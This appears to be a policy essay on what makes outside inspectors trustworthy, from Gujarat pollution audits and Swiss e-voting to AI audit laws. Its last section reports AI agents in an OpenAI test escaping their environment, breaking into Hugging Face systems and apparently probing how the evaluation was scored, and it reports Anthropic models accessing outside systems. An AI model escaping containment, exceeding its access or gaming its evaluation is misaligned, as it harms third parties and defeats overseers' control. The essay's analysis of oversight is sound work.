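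A mistake in one teacher's data could also affect other teachers' scores. In a simplified example, three teachers' students improve by 4, 5 and 9 points. The average is 6, so the teachers score −2, −1 and +3. If the 9 should have been a 6, the average falls to 5 and the correct scores are −1, 0 and +1. The first two teachers would not find the mistake by checking their own students' tests. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

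The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. The controllers had learned about the laboratory's methods and could question its director, but they couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that they had a right to test the accuracy of the results on their own behalf. If teachers have the same right, an audit commissioned by the district may not be enough, and a teacher may be entitled to have her own expert check the score.

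The district argued that teachers had no constitutional right to SAS's trade secrets. The judge agreed, but held that protecting trade secrets didn't justify violating teachers' rights. If the algorithm had to stay secret, the district should stop using it for such decisions. Under Baroness Hale's similar solution, the government could keep its evidence secret but could not then use it against the suspect.

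The judge had only refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim before trial. This was not a final judgment, and the two sides later settled. The American Federation of Teachers, whose side had brought the case, said the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to fire teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

The teachers also lost an important part of their case, which was whether the scores measured good teaching. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put teachers of English learners and of high-achieving students at a disadvantage. The judge treated this as a separate issue from whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. He held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the teachers couldn't win by showing that the measure was poor. They would have had to get that standard changed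 through politics or negotiation.

### When courts assume that the computer is right

In England, the law made it even harder for people to challenge a computer's figures. The Post Office kept its local branches' accounts on Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought.

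Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, as the Law Commission had recommended, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults, so sub-postmasters had great difficulty obtaining it.

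Seema Misra, a pregnant sub-postmaster in Surrey, was convicted of stealing about 74,000 pounds and sentenced to 15 months in prison in 2010. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more data about Horizon, and a Fujitsu engineer had testified for the prosecution. In 2013, a barrister advising the Post Office warned that the engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about. Sub-postmasters appealing against their convictions didn't see this advice until 2020.

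After a group of sub-postmasters sued, the High Court found in 2019 that Horizon contained faults that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Fujitsu had kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024.

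Even very accurate software would not have justified the presumption. Suppose that in one year, software covering 10,000 branches correctly reports shortfalls at 10 where the sub-postmaster stole money and wrongly reports them at 10 others. It is right about 99.9 per cent of branches, but half of the sub-postmasters it implicates are innocent. A court therefore needs to know what caused the shortfall at a particular branch, and the defendant may be able to help only if she can see the transactions and the log of known faults.

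In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested exempting material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from any change, so that courts wouldn't have to examine every phone and device. That seems reasonable for simple machines that people can test. For complex accounting software, the side that relies on the records should have to show they are reliable, because it usually has much better access to the system.

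### What has to reach the person affected

A benefits office guided by these rulings would let delegates inspect some material that the claimant could not see. But whenever the claimant might have an answer that the delegate lacks, the office would have to tell her enough to give that answer.

| Material | Could a delegate inspect it alone? | What the claimant should receive |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's source code | Yes, if the vendor has a real trade secret | A plain account of how the software used her data |
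| Another person's payroll records | Yes, to protect that person's privacy | The employer, dates and amounts that the office attributed to her |
| An informant's identity | Yes, if there is a real risk to the informant | The specific allegation, with dates and places |
| Her own payroll and bank records | No | Copies she can check |
| The rule for a false declaration | No | The published rule, including the 10 per cent threshold |

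The table applies the courts' reasoning to a case that none of them decided, and they might disagree about parts of it. The Houston judge might also want the claimant's own expert to have a chance to test the software. That would help, because an auditor working for the office might not look very hard for evidence that the office is wrong.

A notice saying "our system found inconsistencies in your income" would put her in the position of a suspect told only that he has links to terrorists. The office could instead tell her that it had counted 500 euros a month in deposits as wages, and that without them it wouldn't have suspended her payments. She could then send proof that the deposits were her sister's loan repayments. She wouldn't need to see the source code, and an auditor could still check whether the software made the same mistake in other cases.

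The claimant also needs this information when the office suspends her payments, because her rent is due on Friday and winning a lawsuit could take years. AF's case had already gone through eight substantial hearings when the Lords decided it, and they sent it back for another. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019 in a dispute over a phone contract that cost 10 euros a month, but more than five years later she was still trying to have the ruling enforced. Few people appeal even when they can do so without going to court.

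## What makes inspection by experts trustworthy in practice?

If only an auditor may see the vendor's source code, the claimant has to rely on that auditor to inspect it properly and report the findings. Governments have long relied on experts for similar checks in other fields, including factory pollution, online voting, health research and aircraft. The best evidence comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed how auditors got work and were paid, then measured how often the auditors told the truth.

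### Auditors who worked for the polluter

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court because industrial waste was flowing into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds evaluations of public policy. In response, the High Court required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors would visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and smoke, and report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. But each factory chose its own auditor and paid the auditor directly.

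The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Every audit team needed members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm couldn't stay with the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all thought the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly 480 dollars at the time. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. Factories could also shop around for lenient auditors, so auditors known for leniency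 got more work.

### Four changes at once

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 factories that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly put 233 factories under the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

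- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
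- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some factories under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. The auditors had reported dust and soot from the factories' boilers as over the legal limit in only 7 per cent of readings, while the colleges found it over the limit in 59 per cent. The auditors reported 73 per cent of readings as just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent in the colleges' checks. Many auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without looking too good.

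Across all the pollutants, the old system produced about 29 false passes for every 100 readings, and the new system produced about 5. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39 per cent of the dust readings just under the limit, while the repeat checks put only 14 per cent there.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing result at a factory under the new system, so better auditors moving to that system can't explain the improvement. A reader also couldn't have used a firm's credentials to tell which of its reports to believe.

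### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the researchers' own research network, J-PAL, reports a 28 per cent fall in air and water pollutants, which makes the result for air look firmer than it was.

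A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also explain part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions and many were still over the limit afterwards.

The regulator's penalties may explain why the dirtiest factories responded most, since a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit.

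Accurate inspection helps only if someone acts on the results. Manufacturers had complained in court that the regulator never did anything with the audits. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the High Court ruled in 2010 that the audits must continue and that the regulator must act on them rather than leave the data unused. An audit of the benefits software would need the same follow-up. If the auditors find that the software wrongly flags shift workers but the office keeps suspending their payments, even an honest audit does not help the claimant.

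### What the trial can't separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test every change separately, and they thought some would fail on their own. If nobody took second readings as a check, an auditor could collect a higher fee without taking any readings at all. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win clients, even with some repeat checks. Random assignment wouldn't achieve much if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

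The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling during 2009, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began in 2010. Nothing similar happened under the old system. The bonuses probably made the auditors more honest, but they were not introduced at random, and more audit firms joined the new system that year, which may explain part of the jump.

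The bonuses can't be the whole explanation, either. By the researchers' rough estimate, taking the readings added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs per audit, but the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have skipped the readings. Many of those who took them were probably worried about losing future work or their certification.

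Repeat checks are a particularly good way to discipline inspectors, because an inspector handles many cases. Suppose an auditor invents readings at ten factories, and each factory has a 20 per cent chance of a repeat visit. The chance that at least one visit exposes him is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

or 89 per cent. So even if nobody rechecks the claimant's own file, she benefits when an auditor who might have invented results for people like her expects to get caught.

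The repeat checkers must be honest too, and the researchers warn that they might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The bonus also rewarded agreement with the repeat check, not accuracy itself, so if both teams used the same faulty instrument, the auditor would earn a bonus for matching the wrong reading. For the benefits software, a second team that only reran the vendor's test files would have this problem, so it should phone the employers again.

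Gujarat adopted part of the package across the state in 2015. The regulator's software now assigns auditors to factories at random, and the fee is fixed in advance. But 3ie found that repeat visits to factories had still not begun in 2019. Officials read the audit reports instead, which would be unlikely to catch a plausible but invented reading. A former official said that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. The trial's results therefore don't show how honest audits are under the scheme Gujarat adopted.

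In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental audits. They require auditors to be assigned at random and let the government bar those who falsify data, but leave fees to later guidelines. They provide for official verification only "as and when required", which is much vaguer than a known 20 per cent chance of a check. Auditors also commit misconduct if they disclose confidential project information without permission, so people living beside a factory may still depend on officials to tell them what an auditor found.

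### A flaw in the published code

Gujarat's auditors often knew how to find the truth but had reasons not to report it. When software is complicated, even honest inspectors may miss a fault. That seems to have happened with an online voting system that Swiss Post, the postal service, planned to offer with the technology company Scytl.

In February 2019, outside researchers gained access to the code, and Swiss Post began a public test in which people could try to break into the system. About two weeks into the test, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that an insider could alter votes and still produce a proof that the system would accept.

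The fault was in the part of the system that shuffles the encrypted votes so that nobody can match a vote to a voter. Whoever runs the shuffle might replace some votes, so the system also requires a mathematical proof that the same votes went in and came out. This proof uses commitments, in which the person running the shuffle fixes a number without revealing it and shouldn't be able to change it later.

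In simplified form, she commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing a scrambled version of

m + xr

The set-up lets her calculate this scrambled total even though nobody is supposed to know x. Without x, she can't find a different m and r that give the same total. But suppose she knows that x is 5. Then m = 3 with r = 4 gives a total of 23, and so does m = 8 with r = 3, so she can commit to 3 and later open the envelope and claim that it contained an 8.

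The Swiss system created its secret values in a way that let an insider learn them. Anyone with this knowledge, called a trapdoor, could replace votes, adjust the numbers in the proof, and still pass the check meant to detect the change.

In replies published by Tech Monitor, Scytl said the affected feature had never been used in a real Swiss election, and Swiss Post said an attacker would need control of its secure computer systems and help from several insiders. Both points make actual fraud less likely, but they don't excuse the flaw, because the proof was meant to let people check the result without trusting the insiders.

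The same researchers soon found a second, less serious flaw in the same area of the system. The certification and approval process run by the Federal Chancellery, which supervises online voting, had not kept out either flaw. Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* reports that the Chancellery then confirmed a review of that process.

Access to the code made the discovery possible, but the researchers also needed the freedom to publish what they found. In slides from a talk, Lewis (2019) says the team decided not to sign any non-disclosure agreements and contacted Swiss Post only as a courtesy. If they had promised to keep quiet, Swiss Post might have been able to control what the public learned and when.

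Switzerland has since written much of this into law. Under the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* (2022), the Chancellery commissions independent experts to examine the system's cryptography, software, operation and protection against intruders. The cantons, which run the elections, must ensure that the source code and documentation are public, with instructions that let outside experts run the system on their own computers.

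They must also publish evidence that the program in use was built from the published code. Otherwise, outsiders might examine one version while the election runs on another. The benefits office would face the same problem if the vendor updated its software after an audit.

The rules also require a permanent bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 22 September 2023* (2023) records 18,500 euros in payments since the previous update. The company had rejected four reports and was still reviewing seven others. Swiss Post and the firm that helps run the programme decide which reports deserve a reward, so researchers need to be able to publish findings that the company rejects.

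The Swiss case can't show how often publishing code leads someone to find a flaw, because nobody knows how many flaws outsiders have missed. It also doesn't resolve the German court's objection that ordinary voters can't evaluate source code. Swiss voters still depend on experts, but those experts now include people whom neither the government nor Swiss Post chose.

### Checking a study without publishing people's records

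Publishing health data may reveal patients' secrets, just as publishing source code may reveal a company's. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities and found higher death rates where the air contained more fine particles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this result when it set limits on such particles in 1997. The researchers had promised to keep participants' information confidential, so critics in industry objected that the government was basing expensive rules on data they couldn't check.

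Krewski, Burnett and colleagues (2005) explain in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study, Part I* that the EPA, industry and non-governmental organisations all called for an independent reanalysis. The Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both the EPA and the motor industry, organised the reanalysis, and Daniel Krewski led the team. The published report, *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (Health Effects Institute, 2000), also covers a second large study of air pollution and deaths.

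The team compared a sample of the original records with the data used in the analysis and recalculated the results. It then tried other statistical models and looked at whether factors such as climate, other pollutants or people's economic circumstances might explain the deaths. These further checks were important because a calculation with no arithmetic errors can still rest on a bad assumption.

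The reanalysis largely confirmed the original findings and added to them. Fine particles seemed to pose less risk to people with more education, and deaths were also linked to another pollutant, sulphur dioxide. Critics had a stronger reason to accept the result than if Harvard had checked its own work, and the participants' records remained private.

A reanalysis can't correct every weakness in a study, since it uses the same people and measurements. New data can help. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes a 2017 study that used Medicare health insurance records and also found that fine particles raised death rates, even at levels below the national limit.

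This didn't end the argument over what critics called "secret science". In 2018, Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, proposed that the agency base important rules only on studies whose underlying data were publicly available. The EPA adopted a weaker version in January 2021, but a federal court struck it down within weeks.

In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It tells federal agencies to publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, but makes exceptions for legal restrictions and policies that protect personal information. At each agency, a senior appointee chosen by the agency head handles alleged violations of the order.

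People have good reason to demand public data, since a small group of approved experts may share the same blind spots. But removing names from health records doesn't always make them anonymous. Someone who knows a neighbour's town, age and date of death may pick out that neighbour's record. If an agency could use only fully public data, it might have to ignore some of the best evidence about what makes people ill.

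The exceptions in the 2025 order allow confidential reanalysis, but a lot depends on who decides what counts as a violation. An appointee who answers to the head of the agency may have a political interest in the result. The Six Cities reanalysis was more convincing because groups with opposing interests supported it.

The benefits office's data raise the same difficulty. To learn whether the software treats shift workers unfairly, auditors need thousands of payroll and bank records, which the office can't publish. It could give the complete records to a team acceptable to both the vendor and a claimants' group, and publish the team's methods and results. Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish the records, but it doesn't justify withholding them from all independent reviewers.

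### When the company inspects itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, lets some manufacturers carry out checks on its behalf. At Boeing, selected employees work in a separate unit and act with the FAA's authority. They know the aircraft well and can follow the work closely, but Boeing pays their salaries.

The dangers of this arrangement became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the aircraft from the FAA, and that the FAA's way of overseeing Boeing created conflicts of interest.

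Those failures concerned the approval of the aircraft's design. The FAA also took back the separate task of issuing airworthiness certificates. Each new aircraft needs one before delivery, and issuing it doesn't mean approving the design again, according to the aviation magazine Airways. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems.

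Putting the regulator in charge of the final check did not solve the production problems. The FAA had been issuing the certificates for all new 737 MAX aircraft since 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new one in flight because bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing. An inspector who sees an aircraft at the end of production may be unable to see what happened behind a panel weeks earlier.

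In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again. The FAA (2025) said that it and Boeing would issue them in alternating weeks, which would free more inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The FAA (2026) reported that its findings and Boeing's were comparable over eight months. From 20 July 2026, it let Boeing issue certificates for all new aircraft of both types.

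Returning the authority to Boeing in stages was sensible, but the FAA's announcement gives no figures that would let outsiders compare Boeing's inspections with the FAA's. Boeing also knew which weeks it was responsible for. Similar findings could mean that both groups inspected well or that both missed the same faults. The comparison would be more convincing if the FAA reinspected a random sample of the aircraft Boeing had passed, without telling Boeing which ones, and published the results.

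The FAA's power to take back the certificates was still valuable. It could use this power because its own inspectors could do the work. But the FAA acted on the 737 MAX only after hundreds of people had died, so a regulator also needs to decide in advance what would make it withdraw an inspector's authority.

### Seven conditions

These cases suggest conditions that an institution should meet before asking citizens to rely on its inspectors. The table applies them to the benefits software.

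| Condition | What the benefits software would need | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection and pay | A public body assigns auditors at random and pays them a fixed fee from a common fund | Experiment in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Repeat checks | A second team phones employers again for a random sample of files | Experiment in Gujarat, as part of a package |
| Consequences for bad inspection | Auditors who often report false results lose pay or their licence | Experiment in Gujarat, as part of a package, with weaker separate evidence for the bonuses |
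| Sufficient access | Auditors see the code, the records and the version of the software in use | Single cases: Swiss voting and the Six Cities reanalysis |
| Published standards and findings | The auditors publish their tests, their results and any limits on what they could examine | Single cases: Swiss voting and the Six Cities reanalysis |
| Room for outsiders to challenge | Other experts and claimants' groups can report faults, publish them and get an answer | Single case: Swiss voting |
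| Power to withdraw the delegation | A public body can suspend the auditors' authority and has someone else who can do the work | Single case: Boeing |

The Gujarat trial is strong evidence that changing the auditors' incentives made them more honest. It doesn't show that random assignment, repeat checks or penalties would work as well on their own. An office that adopts random assignment because it's cheap but postpones repeat checks because they're expensive can't expect the same 80 per cent reduction in false reports.

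Measuring pollution again is also easier than repeating many other inspections. If auditors had to judge whether the 10 per cent threshold is fair, paying them to agree with a second team would only encourage them to match its opinion.

The evidence from single cases is less certain, but access, unlike the other conditions, also has a simple logical reason behind it. Even an honest auditor can't find a fault in records he isn't allowed to see. The case for outside challenge depends more on circumstances. It worked in Switzerland because three skilled people took an interest, and a less prominent system might attract no one. The office may therefore need to pay a claimants' group to hire its own statistician.

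Some of the conditions also conflict. If auditors publish every test in advance, the vendor can tune its software to pass. The office could publish the rules and the kinds of test beforehand but keep the particular files secret until the audit is over. Similarly, auditors in Gujarat knew the chance of a repeat check but not which readings the colleges would choose.

Meeting the conditions would cost money. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They call these numbers far from definitive, and the numbers can't be applied to a benefits office. Still, comparing the price of two audits probably isn't enough, since the cheap audits in Gujarat were cheap partly because the auditors hadn't done the work.

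The power to withdraw the software may be the hardest to keep. If the office has dismissed most of its caseworkers to save money, it can't easily switch the software off when an audit finds that the software wrongly accuses shift workers. Parliament could give the audit office the legal power to suspend it, but payments would stop unless enough people still knew how to decide a claim by hand.

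## Do today's arrangements for checking AI meet these conditions?

The FAA could take back Boeing's authority to certify aircraft because it had granted that authority. At the end of 2026, hardly anyone holds a comparable mandate to inspect AI models. Developers still do most of the checking. The law firm Cooley explains in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that laws in California, New York and the European Union generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage those risks. Several new laws and pledges would bring in outside inspectors. Most are too recent to show how well the inspectors will work, but we can compare the rules with the conditions above.

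*Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, argued that companies should have to prove their AI systems work as claimed. It considered voluntary certificates from an independent body and compulsory licences before release. Critics warned that licences would protect large developers from new competitors, while OpenAI supported them for the most capable future models. Illinois has since chosen a milder rule, under which developers need no licence but must pay for a yearly audit.

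### An auditor of the developer's choosing

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement from 2028 to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

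Each developer chooses its own auditor and may pay the auditor directly. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, and lenient auditors got more work. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five more years. This year's fee is safe whatever the auditor reports, but a harsh report could cost the auditor $10 million in later fees.

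The Act doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors, a second team to repeat part of the audit, or a penalty for auditors who approve too easily. Illinois could add random assignment fairly simply. The state will already charge developers a share of what the Act costs to administer, so it could collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

The rules on access are better, since the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including full versions of documents that the public sees only in part. But the auditor may have to read them on the developer's premises, and the developer may forbid notes or copies. An auditor without notes would struggle to defend a finding a year later, and a second auditor would have little to recheck.

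The audit is narrower than the Act's title suggests. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's own published account of how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it then does. If a developer sets its danger threshold so high that no model reaches it, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer has followed its framework. Abiri makes a related point about Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online posts somewhat like a court. He argues that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but don't justify giving a private company so much power over public speech.

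Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and must justify them as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general may ask to see the report, but the Act allows that copy to be redacted too. In CK's case, by contrast, the company had to give the disputed material to an authority or court, which decided what she could see.

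A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to 1 million dollars, or up to 3 million for a later violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, 1 million dollars is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and the Act doesn't let the auditor or the state switch off a model because of a bad report. Employees who work on safety are legally protected when they report dangers, and their reports may expose things an auditor misses. The public can also report serious incidents, but the state has to review only the developers' reports.

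The Act would not help the benefits claimant, because it covers only risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. It doesn't cover software that wrongly stops thousands of people's payments.

### Registering the inspectors

California's latest laws regulate AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them in September 2026, CIO Dive reported. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They may not look for a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if their ties to it would compromise their independence.

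In California, anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct. The state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register, and refer the case to the attorney general. Unlike the Illinois Act, this gives auditors something to lose. But someone has to notice the misconduct first, and a reader who sees only a redacted report can rarely tell whether the auditor did the work. Gujarat could also remove dishonest auditors, yet many still made up pollution readings. The threat would be more credible if California had a second team repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests.

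The other law covers "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that a state agency must take steps by 2028 to select and regulate these organisations, and must consult working groups about standards. The organisations will report every year to the agency and the legislature, so elected politicians can question their work. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the law, describes the scheme as voluntary.

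An earlier version of the law would have done more to settle which standards count. It would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and one for going well beyond it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no such commission. The working groups may still recommend good standards, and outsiders can take part in them, but it's less clear who must defend those standards.

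### What European authorities can demand

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can tell a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

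Under the EU's AI Act, the developer doesn't choose the inspector, and the Commission can have a model taken off the market after a bad finding. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. But the Commission decides whether to investigate, so a developer may go for years without an inspection. Confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets and source code, which limits what outsiders can learn from an evaluation.

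The claimant's case would come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include software that helps decide who receives public benefits. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that the provider assesses its own system for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. The provider is usually the vendor, but if the benefits office builds the software on a bought-in model and runs it under its own name, the office may be the provider and would then assess its own software.

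The Act also sets up a database of high-risk systems. The claimant could look up who provides the software, what it is for, and roughly what data it uses and how it works. She couldn't look up systems for policing, migration, asylum or border control, because only the Commission and national authorities can read those entries. People who face deportation have even more at stake than she does, and they depend entirely on officials to read the entries, though there may be good reasons to keep smugglers from learning how border software works.

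She could complain to a national authority, which must take complaints into account in its supervision but need not reopen her case. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

### Promises to let outsiders in

Companies can agree to outside audits without a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings could change auditors or leave, and would risk mainly its reputation.

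Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give outside evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Evaluators working inside a company could see a decision while the company can still change it, whereas a yearly auditor may arrive after the company has replaced the model. Evaluators on the inside might also notice what a company leaves out of its documents.

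Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that most AI companies let outsiders ask questions, issue warnings or publish, but not stop anything. They want each company to name the person who can stop a model, say when that power took effect, and show that someone has used or tested it. They also want companies to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. That count would be more informative than a promise of access, though a company could inflate it by including trivial changes. Their argument is about how to design institutions, and nobody has yet measured how well embedded evaluators do the job.

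| Arrangement | Who selects the inspector | What the inspector sees | What the public sees | Who can challenge | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer, which also pays | Full documents, under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can sue; the public can report incidents | Fines of up to 3 million dollars per violation |
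| California's register and verification organisations | The state decides who qualifies | Depends on the audit | The auditor's registration details | Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct | The auditor can lose registration |
| European Commission, general-purpose models | The Commission | Documents and, on request, the model and source code | Nothing that would reveal trade secrets or source code | A scientific panel, and companies that build on the model | Withdrawal of the model, and fines |
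| EU rules for high-risk systems | Usually nobody, as the provider assesses itself | The provider's own records | A database entry, unless it is in the restricted section | Anyone can complain to a national authority | Withdrawal, and fines that vary for public bodies |
| White House Accord | The companies arrange an external auditor | No enforceable right to see anything | No enforceable duty to publish | No enforceable right | Nothing a court can impose |
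| Embedded evaluators | The company admits them | What employees can see | No legal duty to publish | The evaluators can ask, warn or publish | The company decides |

Only the Commission combines independent selection with the power to act on what it finds. Unlike the Gujarat trial, none of the six arrangements requires a second team to repeat a random share of the inspector's work.

### Who can check the investigators?

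In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the incident, and two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, published their own.

METR called its work a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Most of the evidence was in OpenAI's records, which METR had no legal right to see, so it could investigate only if OpenAI agreed. Such agreements can give a company a lot of control. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 model in 2025, it disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. That disclosure was useful because it told readers who could have removed material from the report. Readers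 of any later investigation need the same information, and they also need to know whether the investigators or the company chose which records the investigators read.

METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Readers can compare this figure with the other reports and ask what counted as taking part, but they can't recount the agents without their records. OpenAI could allow a partial check without publishing those records by letting a second team examine the records of 100 agents chosen at random. If METR's count is right, the team should find about 58 participants, and 19 out of 20 such samples would contain between roughly 49 and 67. If the team found only 30, either the count was wrong or the two teams had defined participation differently.

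METR also judged that the attack seemed to aim mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored, not at stealing the answers. A recount can't settle whether this is right, because a reader would need to see typical messages, and any that conflict with this judgment, to tell whether another explanation fits equally well.

Redwood's report gives readers another outside account. How much it adds depends on whether Redwood worked from separate evidence.

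Full access wouldn't have guaranteed an early warning either. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's finding that OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. Anthropic was right to search and to publish the results, but someone else should repeat part of such a search, because the company didn't find all four incidents at first.

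### What developers have reason to keep secret

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything an inspector sees. Details of how a company guards its models could help someone steal one. A full record of a test in which a model gave dangerous advice would pass that advice on to every reader. Competitors could copy a training method that was expensive to develop. The Illinois Act allows redactions for such reasons, and for national security.

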